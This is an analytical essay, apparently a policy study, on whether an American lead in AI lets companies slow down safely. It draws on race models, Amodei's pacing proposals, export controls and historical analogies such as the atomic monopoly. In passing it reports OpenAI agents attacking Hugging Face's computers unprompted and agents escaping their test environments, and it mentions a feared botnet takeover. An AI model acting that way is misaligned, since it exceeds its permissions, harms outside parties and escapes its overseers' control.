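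The formula follows from the second team's choice. To overtake, that team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake, so s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If two teams have an enmity of 0.8 and the leader has a small lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.05, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05). With a large lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%.

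| Leader's advantage | Risk at enmity 0.4 | Risk at enmity 0.8 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |

These percentages are not forecasts. A rival could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions, and nobody knows how many months such a lead represents. But the direction of the effect supports Amodei, since a larger lead makes the winner more careful.

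The same formula provides the best objection to his policy. Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubled both wouldn't reduce it at all. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and merging projects. Export controls are close to the opposite of sharing technology, so here the model supports Anthropic's critics. It can't settle the question, though, because nobody has measured how much the controls have raised enmity, or how much would exist without them.

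### More rivals and more information

The paper also compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 60% |
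| their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams always raises the risk if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or if they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk when skipping precautions gives a big advantage, but can lower it when skill matters much more than skipping precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

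In the model, development is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such teams may still skimp on safety, as the 60% risk with five teams shows, but less than a team that knows a rival is just behind. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

The result about the number of teams is awkward for Anthropic. A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and the leader may be only a few weeks ahead of it even if China is a year behind. In the model, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead over its closest rival, and chip controls don't widen that lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a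 fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

Amodei says a law could slow all the American companies at once. But in September 2026 he conceded that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support, and in early December he was still proposing such a law. Until one passes, a national lead over China gives an individual company little room to be careful.

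### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model. It assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other, that their knowledge is either perfect or absent, and that the outcome arrives at once, before teams can watch and respond to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, whoever causes it.

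For the US and China, the model's largest omission is probably the loser's AI. In the model, the race ends when the winner builds its AI, and nothing the other teams do afterwards matters, but a country that came second would go on to build its own. Even if a careful American company avoided a disaster in 2028, a careless Chinese one could still cause it in 2029, unless the US used its AI to prevent that.

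A wider lead may even make the follower more careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reaches this conclusion, and also calculates what happens if each of two players commits to being always safe or always unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe if unsafe development carries a disaster risk below about 52%, and for both to be safe if the risk is above about 92%. Between those figures either outcome can persist, so much depends on what each player expects the other to do.

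### Can self-interest slow a race?

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and asked when the firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper opens with Amodei's September essay. It is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh thought the results might also apply to the US and China.

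In the model, a firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

The outcome depends on λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

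- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace. This threshold is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain a slower pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. This threshold is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival's speed doesn't change.
- Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are possible.

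In one of the paper's examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and λ is 0.9. The leader is willing to pause if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. If the rival will race whatever happens, racing is worth slightly more to the leader (0.3448) than pausing (0.3396), so the leader races and both firms are permanently in danger.

In this model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so only a firm that is ahead can reduce it by stopping alone, and only until the follower catches up. This is probably the best theoretical support for Amodei's position. It also explains why the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. There, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision whether to wait, so players race however terrible it would be.

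However, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't always use its advantage in this way. If safety research is too far behind, waiting for it isn't worthwhile, and the leader keeps racing despite the danger. When the leader does pause, the follower catches up, and both firms then go slowly. Amodei, by contrast, wants to give up only part of a lead.

The two papers also seem to disagree about information. Armstrong's teams are safest when they know nothing, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. In their model, a firm that secretly abandons the slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. Armstrong's teams have no chance to respond, so information can only tempt them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to a race that lasts for years, which is a reason to let outsiders see what companies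 are building.

### The plan to spend the lead

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan based on the idea of a buffer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said it was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He feared that in 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

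He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed, models were advanced enough that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. This is a sensible reason to save a lead for later, but for years a company that intends to slow down at the right moment will behave just like one that never intends to.

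Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean a halt to training. The plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

China limits how far the second step can go. As Bauschard paraphrases the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expected the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided a disaster, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

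Amodei therefore wanted a longer US lead over China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that the US sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment, and reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and remote access. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

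The timing is a problem because the danger he described could arrive in 2027, while a lead that widens over three to five years would be longest between 2029 and 2031. American companies would have to start by using the lead they already had. In his 2025 example, the US used a quarter of a two-year lead. The best Chinese model was roughly five months behind the frontier in July 2026, and a quarter of that lead is about five weeks.

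Bauschard objects that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that governments will be able to command it. If American companies cannot control their systems, Bauschard argues, being first only means that they lose control first. Amodei could reply that this risk is why he wants to use the lead to work on alignment, which answers the objection if the lead gives them enough time.

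### A few months or many years?

Amodei keeps the same position in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now proposes a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei also asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

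The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even if AI helps with the research. If he is right, a unilateral slowdown would use up the American lead long before researchers solved the problem, so the US would probably need an agreement with China.

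His group's forecasts suggest how little time the current proposals would buy. All are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The first row generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model. Even so, a delay of 3.5–5 months is about as long as the whole American lead in July 2026, so one moderate safety rule would use up nearly all of that lead if China kept its previous pace.

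But China would probably slow down too, because it would have less to copy. In the illustrative model used earlier, a follower 4.7 months behind would need 6.4 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Amodei's rule that a country can slow only by the length of its lead is therefore slightly too strict, by about seven weeks in this model.

Parrack objects to measuring the lead in months. He argues that the real American advantage is compute, which lets US companies slow down without falling behind. A US company could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips, or use, say, twice as much compute for research as China and devote the rest to safety, security and serving customers. A careful pace might not even delay progress overall. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and steadier development might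 have avoided some of that.

This makes the rival's speed, rather than the length of the lead, the limit on a slowdown. The US couldn't go slower than China for long, but it could match China's pace for years. The illustrative model gives a rough estimate of the time gained. If the leader works 1.9 times as fast as the follower does unaided, and dangerous AI is 12 months away at full speed, slowing to the follower's unaided speed would delay it to about 23 months, with the leader still slightly ahead. The 11 months gained is just short of the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two" and far short of many years.

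So the US may have room to slow down, as Parrack argues, but may be unable to slow down enough on its own, as Lifland argues. Parrack acknowledges that his case also requires American companies to act together and to stop China from stealing their models.

The main question is how long it will take to solve alignment, which neither side has a good way to measure. The two sides' standards also differ. Amodei's September claim, that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, could be true even if a good deal of danger remained. In November he made the stronger claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that slowing down within the US would probably be enough, although he notes that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. A lead of months supports the September claim much better than the November one.

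Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down in the meantime. This fallback is much like Amodei's plan and needs a lead for the same reason.

### Have leaders used their lead to slow down?

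Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, but writes that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for more than three months before the public got a similar model. The delay probably cost Anthropic some sales, and a company with a rival just behind it might not have waited. But the delay didn't slow the development of the next model. Staff could use Mythos Preview in their own research throughout, which may even have helped Anthropic move further ahead.

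OpenAI stopped work in 2026 after its agents had escaped from their test environments. This was a response to an accident, not a planned use of a lead, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop if it had been in second place.

Anthropic made its first real attempt to slow its own research alongside the November essay, when it committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland calls this "non-negligible" and useful as practice. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He thinks delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would achieve much less. In his group's model, this delays full automation by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

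Some of the people doing the work saw no restraint before then. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a few days before Amodei published the first essay, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). One researcher's view proves little, but METR's measurements support it. They show that in the autumn of 2026, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

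Amodei's argument depends on the leader having room to slow down, but the leading companies had little, since each had American rivals close behind. Their record therefore doesn't show that a company with a two-year lead, which no AI company has had, would refuse to slow down. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", because other companies speed up to catch the leader. A company that builds a lead in order to slow down later may speed up the race in the meantime. Export controls could produce a lead over China without this effect, but American companies can still get ahead of each other only by going faster.

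## Has leading in a technology brought lasting national power?

A lead in AI could give American companies time to be careful, but Anthropic also expects it to change the balance of power between countries. That expectation assumes that better models quickly add to a country's military and economic strength. It also depends on Amodei's claim that China would gain more than the US if both had equally good AI. No country has had very powerful AI yet, so most of the evidence has to come from earlier technologies.

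### Inventors and adopters

Jeffrey Ding, whose criticisms of Anthropic's timetable appeared earlier, studied this question in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. For each of the three industrial revolutions, when many new technologies appeared together and the ranking of the leading economies might have changed, he compared two explanations of why a country pulls ahead. One is that it dominates the newest industries. The other is that it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more widely than any other country. Such a technology has many uses, keeps improving and works best in combination with other inventions.

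Ding found that the second explanation fits better. Britain rose in the first industrial revolution, although French science was at least as good, because Britain had many more mechanics who could put new machinery to work. In the second industrial revolution, Germany led in chemicals, but the US became the leading economy by using machine tools across a wide range of industries. The third case is especially useful because the expected change did not happen. By the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people thought it would overtake the US. Ding attributes its failure to do so to wider use of computers in the US.

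Each of these technologies took decades to spread, and ChinAI reports that Ding found similar timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a year or two in the best models will matter much less than how well each country uses its models over the following decades.

In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said his book examines how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise, and is not a complete explanation of that rise. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his findings mainly concern economic growth and have less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A sudden advantage in cyberattacks, for example, is largely outside his theory.

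His theory also doesn't count against chip controls as clearly as he suggests. Using AI throughout an economy takes many chips, so a country short of them would struggle to adopt AI as well as to invent it.

### How armies adopted electricity

The best historical evidence on the military question comes from Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), which studies how armed forces adopted electricity between the late 19th century and the Second World War. They chose electricity because nearly everyone accepts it as a general-purpose technology, and compared it with the submarine, an important invention of the same period that had few other uses.

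| Technology | Starting point | Widespread military use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | early 1870s | 1914 | about 40 |
| Radio, British navy | 1888 | 1914 | 26 |
| Radio, German air force | 1888 | 1938 | 50 |
| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 |

The delays were partly organisational. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The most important uses were also hard to foresee. Writers predicted electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

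Ding and Dafoe then compared Britain with Russia. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could listen to detailed Russian orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Yet Russia's submarines were close to Britain's in quality, which suggests that its trouble with electricity came from a weak electrical industry and not simply from a backward economy or a conservative military.

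The study is usually cited against Anthropic's timetable. If AI took as long as electricity, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects would not arrive until around the 2050s. But the study also offers Anthropic some support. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to give a lasting military advantage to countries with a strong civilian industry in them, and reject the common view that these technologies quickly even out military power. The US has the strongest AI industry, so an American advantage could be slow to arrive but hard to remove.

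### Weeks or decades?

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic took the opposite view of timing, writing that a government can deploy a model's new abilities in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". According to ChinAI, the source Anthropic cites is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replied that people have exaggerated how far AI has been built into drones there.

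Even if the figure of weeks is right, it applies to an army at war improving a system it already uses. Ukraine had drones, trained pilots, workshops and constant feedback from the front. A peacetime army would first have to buy the drones, train people and change how its units fight. Fast cycles also help the side that is behind catch up. Russia began using drones guided by optical fibre, which radio jamming can't stop, and Ukraine was soon flying its own.

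The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months has almost no military value. This is probably right for most of what armies do, such as logistics, training and maintenance. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because cyber units already work entirely on computers and a model that finds new vulnerabilities could help them almost immediately. The submarine is a closer precedent for such a tool than electricity.

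Amodei claims that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. But the Marines owed their superiority to rifles, ships, fuel and radios, and to the industry that produced them. Medieval smiths could not have equipped a division even if they had the blueprints from 1945. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to compress centuries of industrial development, as well as research, into three years.

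Bauschard makes a similar point about drones. Someone still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, generate the power, train the units and move the equipment to the war. AI could speed up each step, but a country slightly behind in AI and far ahead in manufacturing might still field more drones.

### Would China gain more from equal AI?

Amodei's second claim rests on that possibility, given China's industrial base and its ability to concentrate on military uses of AI. Similarly, in Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028, government programmes get Chinese companies and the army to adopt slightly weaker models so quickly that power shifts towards China.

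Ding believes that China has the opposite problem, a "diffusion deficit", in which a country is much better at inventing things than at spreading them. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he cites an international index of access to and use of information technology that ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the US. He also counted the universities that could train ordinary AI engineers, setting a low bar of at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, China had 29 and the US had 159.

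Cloud computing, which Chinese businesses use at half the American rate, shows why adoption can be slow. ChinaTalk's *The political economy of China's cloud* explains that many Chinese companies lack the organised data and standard procedures that cloud software needs. Labour is also cheap, so hiring people can be easier than paying for software with uncertain benefits. The same conditions would hold back many uses of AI.

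Some of this evidence is old, though, and other figures favour China. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but the International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2023, compared with 295 in the US. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI strategy* also credits China with advantages in deploying AI. China may well adopt AI faster than the US in factories and more slowly in offices, and factories matter more for making drones.

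Chinese military writers are less confident than Amodei about what China's military could do with AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET, who read dozens of Chinese journal articles, told the Lawfare podcast that the writers worry about being behind the US and think the gap may be widening. They doubt that China can build all the parts of an AI-enabled system for finding and striking targets, although they hope to leap ahead in the longer term. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that researchers feared American AI could help to locate and strike those missiles. Officers in any country have reasons to stress the enemy's strength when they want more money, but neither the journal articles nor the studies support the view that China would automatically gain more from equal AI.

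### The American nuclear monopoly

The US monopoly on the atomic bomb, a weapon that seemed decisive, lasted 49 months, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That is at least twice as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for.

The US used two bombs against Japan, which surrendered within days, although the Soviet declaration of war also contributed. It then wanted several things from the Soviet Union:

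- **Concessions in Eastern Europe.** Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make Soviet leaders easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister joked about it and conceded nothing important.
- **International control of atomic energy.** Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would run all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto punishments for cheating. The US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.
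- **Security for Western Europe.** When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the US sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The blockade ended eleven months later, but an airlift had kept the city supplied, and the bombers could not actually carry atomic bombs.

The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but historians can't be sure that Stalin ever intended one. The bomb did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

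These results were modest partly because the US had few bombs, only 9 in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. They could have done terrible damage but would probably not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start a nuclear war to keep their monopoly, and Soviet leaders could see that. A lead in AI might be easier to use, since a country can carry out a cyberattack without killing anyone, but its value would still depend on what the leading country was prepared to do.

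The way the monopoly ended is a worrying precedent for chip controls. The US kept its designs secret, even from Britain, and tried with British help to buy up the world's best uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But the Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it controlled, and spies gave it the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which its first bomb closely copied. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for one.

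The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is imperfect. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, as a supporter of controls could point out. Nuclear weapons are also a narrow technology. They did little for the rest of the American economy, and owning a bomb did not help scientists invent a better one. The US stayed far ahead in numbers, with about 300 bombs in 1950 to the Soviet Union's perhaps five, but this lead did not compound in the way Anthropic expects a lead in AI to.

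### The missile gap

A decade later, the US made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet strength. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 American intelligence had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, while the US had several dozen.

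Kennedy's defence secretary acknowledged within weeks of taking office that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, yet the US went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew how far behind they were, which was one reason they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Ding sees a broader error in how Americans judged the Soviet Union. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the US. In one comparison of nine fields, it ranked first at pioneering technologies and last at spreading them. Its productivity growth was slowing, but anyone who counted its inventions would have expected the country to keep rising.

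*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, Just Security, October 2026) applies the missile-gap comparison to AI. Vagle argues that people who think a slower American pace would let China win the race misjudge what China can do. The criticism also applies in part to Amodei, who supports a slower pace, but only within the limits of the American lead. If China is weaker than Amodei thinks, the US can slow down more than he allows.

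The analogy has limits. In 1958 the Soviet Union could hide how few missiles it had, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Amodei also does not say that China is ahead. A similar mistake is more likely over things outsiders can't easily see, such as unreleased models, how many chips China can use and how well its army can use AI. Estimates of these could be too high or too low. American intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles in 1958, but it had underestimated the Soviet bomb project in 1949.

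### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The main reply to this history is that AI could do much of the work that made earlier technologies spread slowly. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI model can itself rewrite a company's software, organise its data and teach its staff. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

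The faster AI spreads through an economy, the more it matters which country has it first. Suppose the US gets a powerful model 18 months before China. If the US took ten years to spread it through its economy, China could catch up by doing the same in eight and a half. If the US took only one year, China would finish six months later even if it adopted the model instantly.

AI adoption has so far been very fast in some kinds of work and much slower elsewhere. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but software companies are the easiest case, because their work is already on computers and their staff understand the tools. In the US Census Bureau's survey of all kinds of businesses, the share using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. That is quick by historical standards. Electric motors took 20 years to go from supplying 5% of the mechanical power in American factories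 to supplying 55%. But more than 90% of the businesses surveyed were still not using AI nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, and a business counts as a user even if it has changed little about how it works.

Armed forces probably resemble those businesses more than Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but buying a model is only the first step toward using AI throughout its forces. Ding and Dafoe would not count an army with one electric generator as electrified.

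### How much can a few cases prove?

The answer depends largely on which cases are chosen. A short lead looks unimportant in Ding's industrial revolutions but overwhelming in colonial wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 of its own soldiers. This is the closest historical parallel to Amodei's Marines and swordsmen. But the losing side had no industry that could copy the winner's weapons, while China makes most of the world's small drones and is only months behind in AI.

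Three industrial revolutions are also too few to separate the effects of technology from those of other differences between the countries. Britain had cheap coal and the US had a huge domestic market, and either might have risen without being unusually good at spreading inventions. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case, electricity, can't support firm conclusions about AI, and that military competition has changed since the 19th century.

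None of these technologies could do research, either. Electricity helped scientists design better generators, but it couldn't design them itself. The historical cases therefore can't show whether a lead in AI would compound. They are more informative about how an invention becomes national power, because that still involves building factories, training people and overcoming resistance from officers who would lose authority. Anthropic's claim of "weeks, not years" needs evidence that AI can overcome those obstacles too, and so far the evidence comes mainly from software.

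## Is this a strategy for shaping rivals?

Amodei and Anthropic have often described how an American lead would affect China's decisions as well as its abilities. A lead-based strategy is a plan to gain or keep a lead in order to change what rivals can do or will agree to. Their statements amount to such a strategy if Amodei and Anthropic deliberately seek a lead, explain how it would change rivals' options or choices, and include a plan for using it.

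A leading country can influence others through denial, deterrence, bargaining or inducement. Denial removes an option. For example, China can't build the largest models without advanced chips, whatever it decides. Deterrence leaves the option open but adds a threat of punishment for using it. In bargaining, each side gives up something to get something from the other. Inducement offers a reward for cooperating, often to countries that belong to neither side.

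Denial needs good enforcement to work. Deterrence needs a credible threat and a credible promise to leave the rival alone if it behaves. Bargaining needs something the leader is willing to give up.

### A coalition with a stick and a carrot

Amodei published his fullest plan in October 2024, three months before his essay on DeepSeek. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed what he called an "entente strategy" for democracies, after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. He called it his "current guess" at the best approach. It has four steps:

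1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support.
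4. Its worst adversaries become isolated, and eventually they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

Under the bargain, adversaries would "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits of AI and not having to fight a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

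This is plainly a plan to shape rivals, and it uses all four methods. In it, Amodei had already written that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", so the later phrase about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage did not originate as a response to DeepSeek.

But he was vague about what giving up competition would require of China. It could mean that China stops building frontier models, that it limits its military use of AI, or only that it accepts the coalition's rules. Beijing might conceivably accept the rules, but it's hard to imagine it agreeing to stop building frontier models.

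He also expected democracies to use their better AI to "win the information war", perhaps by providing information and AI services that autocracies could not block. For example, he imagined giving everyone a superhumanly skilled AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. If the coalition pursued both parts of the plan, its deal would be much less attractive to Chinese leaders, because they would have to accept it from governments that were helping Chinese citizens to remove them.

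Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. He did not discuss the difficulty of holding recipients to such promises. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water, after promising both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes. A coalition that shares powerful AI would face the same difficulty.

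### From a bargain to "favorable terms"

Amodei's DeepSeek essay was almost entirely about denial and did not describe any deal that might follow. The other methods reappeared in 2026.

| Text | Denial | Deterrence | Bargaining | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | withhold chips and chipmaking equipment | military superiority | adversaries stop competing and share the benefits | benefits for countries that support the coalition |
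| DeepSeek essay, January 2025 | withhold chips | – | – | – |
| 2028 paper, May 2026 | withhold chips, chipmaking equipment and models | a large AI lead discourages aggression | leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | access to American AI |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | withhold the supply chain from outsiders | mutual defence | membership for countries that meet the coalition's standards | shared chips and economic benefits |

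In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic called an American lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In its better scenario for 2028, the US has "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate. Anthropic expected a large lead to attract allies, and the larger coalition to then extend the lead.

Anthropic also claimed that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. Nuclear history gives this only partial support. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the US had many more warheads. But they did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The Baruch Plan, which the US proposed when it alone had the bomb, failed within months. A weaker country may want an agreement more, but it also has more reason to fear that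 the agreement will keep it weak.

Amodei described the coalition in more detail in June 2026. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, recognise medical approvals on similar terms, and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. He wanted membership to be "as attractive as possible", with "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

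The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the coalition as cooperation mainly among like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. That fairly describes how the coalition would begin, but in principle Amodei would admit any government that accepted the conditions. He also wrote that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is less threatening than the information campaign in the earlier essay.

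The conditions are demanding, however. A member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei wanted in the US. One would stop the government from buying bulk data about its citizens from private companies and analysing it without the usual legal protections. Amodei complained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American law still allowed this, and he was still asking for a change in June. On a strict reading, the US did not yet qualify for the coalition it was supposed to lead. China's government, which relies on surveillance to stay in power, would have to change far more.

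### Do the statements pass the tests?

Amodei and Anthropic seek a lead. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the "prime question" for the US was how to keep China behind in key technologies for as long as possible. Five months later, Anthropic said its policy objective was to build and maintain a lead.

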